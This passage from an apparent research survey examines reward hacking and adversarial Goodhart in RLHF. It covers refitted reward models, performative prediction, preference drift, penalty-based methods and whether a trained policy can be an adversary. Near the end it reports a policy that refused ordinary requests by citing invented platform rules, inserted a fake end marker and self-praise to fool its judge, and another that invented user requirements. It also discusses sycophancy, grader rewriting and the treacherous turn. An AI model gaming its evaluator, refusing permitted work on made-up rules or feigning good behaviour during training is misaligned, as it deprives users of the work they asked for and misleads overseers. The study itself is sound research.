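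The regret column is zero throughout because the bandit problem has no separate true reward. The player's losses are whatever the reward source reports, and the theory measures the player's performance by those losses. An algorithm that adapted perfectly to the sponsor's scores would have no regret and would give the sponsor what the sponsor wanted. An experimenter can use bandit theory to work out how quickly a policy can follow a changing proxy, which is useful if the changes are corrections, but not to decide whether the policy should follow it.

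### Training a reward model against the policy

In deep learning, "adversarial" often refers to a training method. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Each improves by training against the other.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) applies this idea to RLHF. When a policy's outputs have moved away from the labelled responses, the usual remedy is to pay for more labels. The method instead starts with a set of "golden" responses that people wrote or approved, and trains the reward model r and the policy π on a shared objective:

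min over r, max over π of E[r(policy's responses)] − E[r(golden responses)].

Training the policy raises the first term. Training the reward model lowers the whole expression by widening the gap in favour of the golden responses. One constraint keeps the policy near its starting point, and another keeps the reward model consistent with the human preference labels. The policy is frozen while the reward model trains, and vice versa.

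Suppose the policy has found a response that scores 5 when the golden response to the same prompt scores 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the golden response then has only a 27% chance of being preferred. The next update to the reward model raises that probability, which would reach 73% if the two scores were swapped. The update corrects an error that benefited the policy and gives the designers a better proxy. This is refitting, with the golden responses used in place of new labels.

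The policy and the reward model are opponents only in the sense that they push one expression in opposite directions. The same designers wrote both objectives and benefit when both models improve. The method could still introduce errors. If the policy wrote a better response than the golden one, the update would still lower that response's score, and only the preference labels would counteract this. But that error would not be adversarial, since no one gains from it.

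*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this approach "adversarial evaluator adaptation". The survey recommends it because a reward model and a policy that are only updated together can settle on shared shortcuts, while competition forces the reward model to fix its blind spots. *Cooper* (2025) also updates a reward model while the policy trains, using rule-based checks that identify correct answers with high precision, but calls this co-optimising the two. The two methods get their training data differently, but no one benefits from the reward model's mistakes in either method.

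One reward used in music generation changes during training and is also called adversarial. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords under a live melody. When they rewarded harmony alone, the policy repeated a few simple chords that always fit. They therefore added a discriminator that estimates the probability D that a chord sequence comes from real music, and gave the policy an "adversarial reward" of −log(1 − D). Because the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest output, the same chords can receive a different reward later in training.

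If the discriminator learns too fast, the policy has nothing to learn from. After a warm-up period, the researchers update the discriminator only when the policy's recent adversarial reward averages more than 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 63%. Otherwise, they freeze it until the policy catches up. An opponent with its own payoff would have no reason to let the policy catch up. In simulations and in a study with 12 expert musicians, the method's accompaniment was more varied and adapted better than that of reinforcement learning without the discriminator.

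Sometimes the policy gets the name instead. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, study policies that train inside a learned simulator and exploit its mistakes. They propose choosing the simulator M̂ by solving

min over M̂, max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |,

where V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real world M, and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator. They call the policy player the adversary. Because of the absolute value, this adversary does just as well by finding a policy that the simulator underrates as one that it overrates. A policy out for a high score would have no use for the first kind of error, so the adversary here is really a search for mistakes of either sign. In their experiments on control tasks, the approach reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered to policies by a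 factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They present the same framework as a way to address reward hacking in RLHF.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to adversarial Goodhart in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train a policy called the Hacker to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while an Auditor learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The reward model's errors do serve the Hacker's objective, and learning one exploit can lead to others. For example, a Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing in its reward directly encouraged sycophancy. But the designers chose the Hacker's objective so that they could learn from its successes.

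"Adversarial training" uses the word in another sense, and usually means training a model on inputs designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trains reward models this way and uses them for RLHF on two Llama models. These policies tended to stay closer to their starting points than policies trained with ordinary reward models, and a language model judge preferred their responses. The method makes reward models harder to exploit, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit them for a goal of their own.

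### Borrowers who respond to a model

Performative prediction leads to the same confusion without using the word. Perdomo and colleagues remark that people often think of repeated retraining as a "cat and mouse game", which again implies an opponent. Their framework doesn't assume one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) note in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that the function D(θ), which gives the data that results from deploying model θ, doesn't specify any mechanism behind the shift.

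In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model θ between 0 and 1 predicts an outcome that is 0 whenever θ is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever θ is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers who jam whichever road a navigation system recommends could cause this pattern. To the forecaster, they would look the same as an opponent who always does the opposite of what the model predicts.

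In strategic classification, people do have goals, and the procedure that generates D(θ) has three steps:

1. Draw a person with features x and outcome y from the original population.
2. Let the person replace x with the x′ that maximises u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the utility of being judged on x′ and c is the cost of the change.
3. Add (x′, y) to the data.

Only the second step is strategic. If another rule for changing x replaced it, the result would still be a function D(θ), and the general theory would still apply.

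Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A bank predicts default from ten features using logistic regression. The borrowers can alter three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. Their utility falls in proportion to the model's risk score, and the cost of a change is the squared distance moved divided by 2ε, so a larger ε makes changes cheaper. The best response is

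x′ = x − εθ

for each alterable feature. If a feature has a weight of 0.5 in the risk score and ε is 0.2, every borrower lowers that feature by 0.1. This gains 0.05 in utility, costs 0.025 and leaves the borrower 0.025 better off. Their chance of repaying does not change, because the simulation holds y fixed.

The bank then retrains on the altered data, the borrowers respond to the new model, and so on. The theory guarantees that this process converges if ε is less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the bank's loss curves around its minimum and β measures how sensitive the loss gradient is to changes in the data and the model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is one half, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance. In the simulation, retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large.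 Of the values of ε that the researchers tried, the guarantee covered only 0.01.

These borrowers fit the definition of an exploiting agent fairly well, since they have their own payoff, know the model, and change their features to suit it. But the retraining curves don't depend on any of this. A software fault that subtracted εθ from the same three fields would produce the same data, and the bank's model would converge or diverge just as it does now. The exploitation is also fairly mild, because every borrower shifts by the same amount, so every risk score falls equally and the ranking of borrowers stays the same. The bank is worse off if it keeps its old cut-off, because some people who will default now pass.

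Sometimes the model's owner can gain from people's responses. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts coin flips whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the probability of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx, and the model's forecast is 1/2 + θx. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, retraining settles at θ = 0.22, where the forecasts match the true probabilities. The lowest loss is at θ = 0.25, where the forecasts are slightly exaggerated but move the odds far enough from even to make the flips easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and connect it to a digital platform's power over its users. In such a case, asking who gains would lead to the platform, and the people whose behaviour had shifted would have no strategy at all.

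### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework to policies that act over many steps. Deploying a policy π changes the reward function to r_π and the probabilities of moving between states to P_π. As with predictive models, a stable policy is optimal in the environment it creates but not always the best policy overall.

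They illustrate the difference with two actions, a and b. If the policy plays a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always playing b is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per step. At θ = 1/4, the reward for b is higher, and the average reward per step is 1/2 + ε/8. A policy that retrains after each change would drift from this mixture toward always playing b, because b has the higher reward whenever θ > 0.

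Their main experiment is a grid-world in which a principal and a group of followers share control of one actor. The principal chooses a direction for each move, and the followers can allow the move or redirect it by majority. All of them want the actor to reach the goal with a low total penalty. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for some cells and 0.5 for the worst, and a follower who intervenes receives a further penalty of 0.05. The followers differ from the principal only in that each plans with a slightly altered map of the grid.

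The experiment treats the followers as a single second agent. It averages their estimates of how good each action is and turns the averages into probabilities with a softmax function. The function's parameter β sets how sharply small differences affect behaviour. If one of two actions is better by 0.01, the second agent picks it about 52% of the time at β = 10 and about 88% of the time at β = 200. The principal retrains, the second agent responds to the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

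At β = 200, with regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme policies) set to a strength of 1, retraining never reached a stable policy. At β = 10, it reached one only when the regularisation was strong enough. The followers have the same task as the principal and lose the same reward for each cell that the actor enters, but to the principal the failures would look like the work of an opponent who keeps undoing its plans. The instability comes from how abruptly the followers respond, and their different maps give them reasons to intervene.

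The followers in this experiment plan with their own costs, but the theory doesn't model those costs. It requires only that the rewards and transitions change smoothly enough as the policy changes. Mandal and colleagues explain that, unlike earlier work on games between leaders and followers, their framework doesn't model the response as the choice of a rational agent with a utility function. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, count this as an advantage because the framework then covers followers whose utility no one has specified. They also contrast the framework with most work on non-stationary reinforcement learning, in which the environment changes by a limited amount for reasons unrelated to the policy.

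This generality is useful for a theory of when retraining converges, but the framework leaves out the follower's payoff, which matters most in a test of adversarial Goodhart. If an experimenter paid the followers each time the actor entered one of the worst cells, the followers would then be exploiting the principal's policy. The framework would still describe them by r_π and P_π, and the same smoothness conditions would determine whether retraining converged.

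## What happens when a reward source drifts or is refit to the policy?

Human labels can drift because people change their minds, whether or not anyone trains a policy on the labels. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that developers often fit a model to moral preferences people expressed in a single session, and that the model may fail to predict the same people's later decisions. To measure the harm from drift, an experimenter needs drift that follows a known course, so that there is a correct answer to compare against at the end.

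### Preference labels that go out of date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built a testbed of this kind. Its policy learns through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the preference labels themselves. The proxy reward is then implicit in the policy. If π is the trained policy and π_ref the starting one, the implicit reward of response a to prompt x is

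r(x, a) = τ log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + a constant for the prompt,

where τ sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. The more training has raised a response's probability, the higher its implicit reward.

Every label in the testbed has a date from step 1 to step 100, and the test uses the preferences of step 101. In the simplest experiment, eight weights determine which of two actions is better. For the first 33 steps, the odd-numbered weights are 1 and the even-numbered ones are 0. The two values then change gradually and have swapped by step 66.

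Son and colleagues also ran experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For one dataset, they labelled pairs of responses with the reward model PairRM up to a chosen step and with another, ArmoRM, after that. In a second dataset, the labels change from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones. A third uses survey questions about global issues, and the preferred answers gradually change from matching American opinion to matching German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion.

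Ordinary DPO gives every label the same weight, however old it is. Non-stationary DPO multiplies the loss on a label from step t by γ^(100 − t). With γ = 0.95, the value used in the PairRM experiment, a label from step 50 counts about 8% as much as one from step 100. If ArmoRM replaces PairRM at step 81 and disagrees with it about every pair, only about 20% of the labels are up to date, but they carry about 65% of the total weight.

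Ordinary DPO did worse when more of the preferences had changed and when they had changed more recently. In the hardest cases, it trailed non-stationary DPO by as much as 20% at picking the response preferred at step 101, because it had learned the old preferences. On the survey data, ordinary DPO was around 55% accurate and non-stationary DPO was above 60%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. When preferences didn't drift, the two methods did equally well.

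The paper also proves a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Like the bandit researchers, Son and colleagues assume a variation budget B, which limits how much the parameters of the best policy can move in total. For n labels and d features, the shortfall is at most of order

d B^(1/2) n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithms. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods for rewards that stay still have bounds of order n^(−1/2), which need only four times as many.

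These experiments measure how well a policy keeps up with changing preferences. They don't measure overoptimisation, because the test counts correct choices between existing responses and doesn't score what the policy writes. The policy can't have influenced the drift either, since the researchers fixed every label before training began. A label from step 20 was correct at that step and becomes wrong later only because preferences have changed, and no one benefits from the error.

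### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf and colleagues measured how much it helps to refit the proxy to the policy. Their gold model stays fixed, so only the proxy and the policy move. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy, which has 410 million parameters, writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The 7-billion-parameter gold model labels the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new proxy, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on the labels.
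4. Reinforcement learning optimises the policy against this proxy for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds of this with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that used four seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh kept a positive gold score even at high divergences. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, although the gains faded after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every design the researchers tried.

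Each new proxy was trained on the latest 1,000 labels, on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, or on every label so far. Using every label worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Part of the advantage must come from quantity, since a proxy trained this way had 4,000 labels by the fourth round, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels reduce overoptimisation. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because a proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 labels still prevented the collapse, with no more data in the fourth round than in the first. Unlike the first proxy's labels, its labels covered responses from an optimised policy.

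Combining the proxy reward models helped less than pooling the labels. The researchers tried averaging the scores of all the proxies so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the proxies' parameters. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging did not clearly improve on using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling the labels.

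The safest choice was to start each round from the original policy. When the researchers carried the latest policy forward instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the old starting point and the optimised policy gave results that improved with each round on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. A better proxy therefore does not undo what a policy learned from a worse one. This seems to be partly because prolonged training had made the policy's outputs less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward.

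Average scores make the refitted proxies look slightly better than they are. Two reward models can have similar averages and still disagree about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which grows as two distributions become less alike. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

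They describe their procedure as performative prediction, specifically "a version of strategic classification", with the reward model in place of the bank and the policy in place of the borrowers who adjust to it. The theory guarantees that repeated refitting settles on a stable reward model only if small changes in the reward model lead to small changes in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this. If two responses have nearly equal scores, a tiny correction to the reward model can reverse their order and switch the policy from one to the other. So the improvement over four rounds is an experimental result, and no theorem shows that it would continue with more rounds.

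### Retraining on a policy's own exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. They used MindEval as an outside measure of quality. In this benchmark, one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

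Training on the reward model alone kept raising that model's score, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour, and it can add one new penalty to a list. A judge model then checks every response against the list, and the training reward becomes

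r_t = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply),

where r_RM is the reward model's score. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer. One penalty applies to replies that ask two or more questions at once, and another to replies that spend three or more sentences restating the client's words before they reach a question.

When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, its average reply showed more than four of the 20 patterns on Dynalize's final list. Four penalties would subtract two points, about twice the average reward-model score of these replies. With Dynalize, the average reply showed fewer than two patterns, and the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the final benchmark score was 60.5 out of 100 with the penalties and 54.8 without them.

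Baldo and colleagues used the list of penalties to repair the reward model itself. From the responses produced during training, they chose ones that triggered no penalty and that the original reward model scored in its top quarter. They paired each with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty, and labelled the penalty-free response as better. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

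The retrained reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. When a policy was trained on it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Dynalize found 15 patterns with the new reward model, most of them new. For example, some replies consisted of a single word or fragment, such as "Night." The original 20 patterns were mainly forms of padding, so the retraining may have overcorrected. A few old patterns also came back, including stacked questions and long restatements.

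The change in the list of patterns suggests that the new pairs corrected many of the old errors and that the policy then found others. The accuracy figures don't show whether the repair worked, because they are averages over the reward model's ordinary test set, and a policy under optimisation soon writes responses unlike those in it.

This conflicts with Wolf and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. They too found that overoptimisation persisted after refitting, and their largest improvements took several rounds of fresh labels. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model once, in one task. Their new labels also came from a rule that combined the penalties with the old reward model's scores, so no psychologist judged the new pairs. Any error the old model made in scoring the clean responses could therefore pass into the new one, whereas a gold model would have labelled those responses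 by the true reward.

Baldo and colleagues had no gold model, and MindEval only estimates the quality of counselling. The language model that rated the conversations had also proposed the penalties, which could have favoured Dynalize, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations from the original runs. All three models rated the Dynalize policy higher at the end, by between 0.45 and 0.64 points. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of judge, although three language models could still share an error that a clinician would not make.

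### Rubrics that change with the policy

A fixed reward source can also fail by becoming uninformative. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike in quality, and an evaluator that gives them all the same score provides no direction for training. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses this with a new rubric for each set of responses. A language model called the generator reads the prompt and the responses, then produces yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A second, frozen model checks each response against the criteria. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and third criteria scores 0.7.

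The researchers train the generator as well as the policy. One part of its objective rewards criteria that separate the current responses. If a share v of the responses meets a criterion, that criterion earns v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half meet it and 0 when all or none do. Reversing every yes-or-no judgment would earn the same reward but rank the responses backwards, so the other part rewards the generator when its criteria reproduce the existing ranking of a separate set of responses.

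To test whether the generator needs updating as the policy changes, the researchers trained both once and then varied the second round. In that round, a generator trained on the original policy's responses improved less than one trained on the current policy's responses, and it sometimes got worse. The policy improved on all four writing benchmarks with the updated generator, and its gains were smaller with the older one.

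In the main experiment, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% for fixed rubrics written by a 235-billion-parameter model. Tencent has since deployed a model trained this way to answer questions in WeChat's search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, the new model increased the number of searches and the time users spent. Both measures are also proxies, since a user may search again because the first answer was poor.

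*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets more of the reward source change. Its reward system is a network in which some nodes score a response and others combine the scores. Every five training steps, a language model examines recent responses and their scores. If it finds a fault, it proposes several revisions, which can change the criteria, how a node turns them into a score, or how the scores are combined. The system then rescores the same responses with the current version and with each revision. It adopts a revision only if the revision corrects the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound.

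Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and on roleplay, and averaged the ratings of three judge models. They also trained a policy from scratch against the final version of the reward system, which they kept fixed.

| Reward system | Writing score | Roleplay score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Revised every five steps | 57.0 | 65.7 |
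| Final version, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

Continual revision produced gains of 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 in roleplay. An audit that the revising model never saw checked the writing responses for known forms of reward hacking. It found them in 6.5% of responses from the model trained with continual revision, compared with 7.7% for the starting model and 13.8% for the model trained on one fixed rubric.

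The most informative result is in the last row of the table, where training on the final proxy from the start left the roleplay policy slightly worse than the untrained model. If each revision had simply brought the proxy closer to the true reward, the final version should have been the best one to train on. It presumably suited a late policy's responses, and an early policy makes different mistakes. On this evidence, a refitted proxy is accurate mainly for the policy it was refitted to. This fits with Wolf and colleagues' advantage from pooling labels, because a pooled proxy keeps its information about earlier policies.

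### Why repairs look like a contest

In these experiments, a policy finds an error, the designers correct it, and the policy finds another. This pattern can arise without an opponent who answers each repair with a new trick, even if it looks like such a contest. Suppose the booking app covers a city with four overrated restaurants, rated 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 stars, and that the city's best restaurant has an accurate 4.5. Each week, the review site checks the restaurant that the app is recommending and corrects its rating. The app then moves on to the next overrated restaurant, and it recommends the best one only in the fifth week. All four errors existed before the first booking, and the restaurants did nothing to cause the changes in recommendation.

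A reward model for language has far more than four errors. Retraining can add new ones, as the one-word counselling replies suggest, and can leave old ones in place. The stacked questions returned after Baldo and colleagues had trained against them, although no one had a reason to bring them back. An error that reappears after a repair does not prove that there is an exploiting agent.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes fixed-evaluator adaptation, in which a system changes repeatedly while its evaluator stays the same, from evaluator–policy co-adaptation, in which someone also revises the evaluator in response. In one example of the fixed case, a system that improved its own prompt made a revision that adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying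 defects didn't change. An optimiser can produce this result without any representation of the evaluator's weakness, just by keeping whatever scores well.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment contains both processes. Within each round, the policy adapts to a frozen proxy for 6,000 steps, and co-adaptation takes place only between rounds. The gold score collapsed in the first round, before any revision, so co-adaptation can't have caused the collapse. Dynalize and EvoRS shorten the cycle to about five steps, which makes the alternation harder to see but doesn't change who is responsible for the revisions. The drift in Son and colleagues' testbed belongs to neither process, because the labels don't change in response to the policy.

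*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* is more pessimistic about co-adaptation. The survey warns of shared blind spots and also argues that the cycle teaches a model to treat its evaluator as something to game. It cites Wolf and colleagues to support the warning about blind spots, but their proxies came closer to the gold model with each round. Their results support the weaker claim that refitting leaves some errors in place and has diminishing benefits. The survey's evidence for the claim about gaming concerns what the policy learns, not whether the evaluator works against the designer.

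None of the evaluators in these experiments gains from misjudging the policy. Wolf and colleagues' gold model applies the same function in every round, whatever the policy does with the result. The model that writes penalties for Dynalize is instructed to look for flaws, and nothing in the experiment rewards it for missing one. EvoRS keeps a revision because it corrected a fault on recent responses. The earlier test on the sponsor can't be repeated here because there is no fee to move.

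The generator in DynamicRubric comes closest to gaining from a wrong proxy, because training does reward it. If the researchers had rewarded it only for separating responses, it could have ranked them backwards without losing or gaining reward. The ranked examples lower its reward for such errors, which aligns that reward with what the designers want. In all of these designs, the policy is the only component whose reward rises when the proxy is wrong.

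## Can the trained policy itself be the adversary?

A trained policy can be the adversary, but only if it has some goal besides the proxy score. If exploiting the proxy's error for a higher score were enough to make a policy an adversary, every experiment in which a policy overoptimises a reward model would already test adversarial Goodhart, without adding a sponsor or a buyer of reviews. The usual definitions differ on what makes an agent an adversary, so they don't settle the question.

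Gao and colleagues treat adversarial Goodhart as a kind of behaviour in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. They don't define manipulation, however. They class the overlong answers that a reward model favours as extremal Goodhart, even though these also raise the score without improving the answer.

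Garrabrant's definition in *Goodhart Taxonomy* depends on the agent's goal, and one of his examples is a policy in training. In a "treacherous turn", an AI system behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is strong. The true goal V is the system doing what people want forever, and the proxy U is the system doing what they want in the training cases, where it lacks the power to take over. The system's own goal W is whatever it wants to do with the universe. Behaving well in training scores well on U and keeps the system in a position to pursue W later. Similarly, in a search for hypotheses that predict well, a hypothesis might predict accurately for a while so that people rely on it, and then use its later predictions to manipulate the world. In both examples the adversary is one of the candidates the optimiser is choosing among, so an adversary need not come from outside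 the training process.

### Cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two families. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a conflicting goal, like the landlord with the seafront sites. In a cobra effect, the regulator supplies the motive by offering an incentive, which changes the agent's goal from G_A to

G_A′ = G_A + M_R,

where M_R is the regulator's metric. The agent keeps its old goal and now pursues the metric as well.

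In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the metric by changing a cause that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. The British officials overlooked that people could breed cobras. If the review site paid restaurants a bonus for every five-star review, some owners would offer a free dessert to anyone who wrote one.

In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among existing options and doesn't change any causes. A chain of fifty restaurants that wanted the bonus might enter only its highest-rated branches, some of which are rated highly because of the view. This selection can worsen regressional Goodhart or push the metric into a range where it no longer tracks the goal.

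Reinforcement learning easily fits the non-causal version of the cobra effect. The designers reward the policy for M_R, the policy shifts toward the outputs that score highest, and at some point the scores stop tracking quality. The formula allows G_A to be zero, in which case G_A′ is the proxy reward. On this broad reading, most reward hacking is a non-causal cobra effect, including the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues attributed mainly to extremal Goodhart.

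The definition's wording gives some reason to doubt this. A regulator who "modifies the agent goal" needs an agent that already has a goal, as the cobra breeders did, and a policy that starts from random weights has none. A language model already trained on human text is a harder case, since it begins reinforcement learning with habits and perhaps something like preferences.

### A policy with no goal but the score

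The broad reading also conflicts with the reason for treating adversaries separately. Garrabrant's adversary works to bring U into line with W, but if a policy's only goal is the proxy score, U and W are already the same. The error raises the policy's score, but the policy gets no separate payoff like the money the restaurant owner made from misdirected diners.

As a working criterion, then, the policy counts as the exploiting agent if it would give up proxy reward to serve another goal, or if it earns proxy reward now as a means to one. In both cases, the other goal must conflict with the true reward.

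The three responses from earlier illustrate the criterion. Their true rewards are 10 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C. The honest but mistaken proxy scores them 9, 11 and 2, and the refitted proxy scores them 9, 8 and 2. Suppose a policy has its own goal, worth 10 points whenever it gives one particular response, and it picks the response with the highest total. This is the cobra formula with a nonzero G_A.

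| Policy's own goal | Pick before refit | Proxy reward given up | Pick after refit | Proxy reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 0 | A | 0 |
| Favours B | B | 0 | B | 1 |
| Favours C | C | 9 | C | 7 |

Before the refit, the policy that favours B behaves the same as the policy with no goal of its own. Afterwards it keeps choosing B, although A now scores one point higher. The counselling policy that found new exploits after its reward model was repaired behaved more like the policy in the first row, which chooses whatever scores highest.

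Reinforcement learning tends to remove behaviour that lowers reward, so the policies in the lower rows might not last long. A policy that could foresee this would do better to take the highest score every time and pursue its own goal after training, as in the treacherous turn. The criterion therefore can't rely only on sacrifices of reward.

This makes the criterion hard to apply. A policy that earns 11 points as an end in itself gives the same answers throughout training as one that earns them to reach deployment unchanged. An experimenter might catch a policy that meets the criterion, but can't conclude from good behaviour in training that a policy doesn't meet it.

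Giving up proxy reward is also ambiguous evidence that a policy is an adversary. A chatbot that declines to flatter a user, even though flattery scores well, gives up proxy reward to be honest. The criterion requires a conflict with the true reward to exclude cases like this, where the designers wanted honesty. Another policy might give up reward out of a habit that training has not yet removed, without pursuing any goal.

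The criterion also excludes a policy that rewrites its grader to give every answer full marks, if the policy wants only the marks. That is manipulation in Gao and colleagues' sense, and most designers would call it an attack. If the policy gives up reward on the present task to gain control of the grader, one could count future scores as a separate goal, but a policy that gives up nothing would still be excluded. A definition based on behaviour is probably better for predicting when scaling laws will fail, since the gold score falls by the same amount whatever the policy's motive. The criterion is more useful for deciding whether someone has a reason to restore an error after the designers correct it.

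Under the criterion, an ordinary reward testbed does not contain the adversarial case unless training has given the policy a further goal.

### Answers that fool the gold model

Even small policies can now manipulate a proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold model. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models on these scores to serve as proxies. Some proxies gave a score directly. Others, called reasoning judges, learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning and wrote out their own before giving a score. The researchers then trained three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

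With the direct judges, most policies showed the familiar pattern, reaching the maximum proxy score of 9 while their gold scores rose and then fell. With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by the gold score alone, the reasoning judges had solved overoptimisation.

However, the most successful policy's answers had not improved. The researchers read about 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same strategy throughout. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change to become successful, the policy refused, claiming that platform rules prohibited writing text. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented rule prohibiting exactly what the user had requested. The researchers revised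 the gold judge's instructions several times to warn about this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 86.2% there and 90.8% on creative writing. The second policy added requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements and favour the answer that met them.

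A gold model's score is the true reward by definition, but in this experiment it no longer matched what anyone wanted. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have led to this. Policies trained with reasoning judges that had not imitated that reasoning showed ordinary reward hacking, with falling gold scores. So did policies trained with a direct judge that used rubrics written by the gold judge. That direct judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 versus 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). A plausible explanation is that the imitators learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so tricks that worked on them also worked on the gold judge.

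If inventing rules to sway a judge counts as manipulation, an 8-billion-parameter policy has done what Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do. But the result gives no evidence that the policy had a goal beyond the score. Training reinforced whichever refusals scored well, and Liu and colleagues describe no case in which the policy gave up reward or used its high scores to get something else.

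### Changing what a policy believes about its grader

When the grader's preferences change, a policy that has learned a trick by rote will keep using it, whereas a policy that tracks the grader will adapt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested which of these describes OpenAI's o3 at four points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

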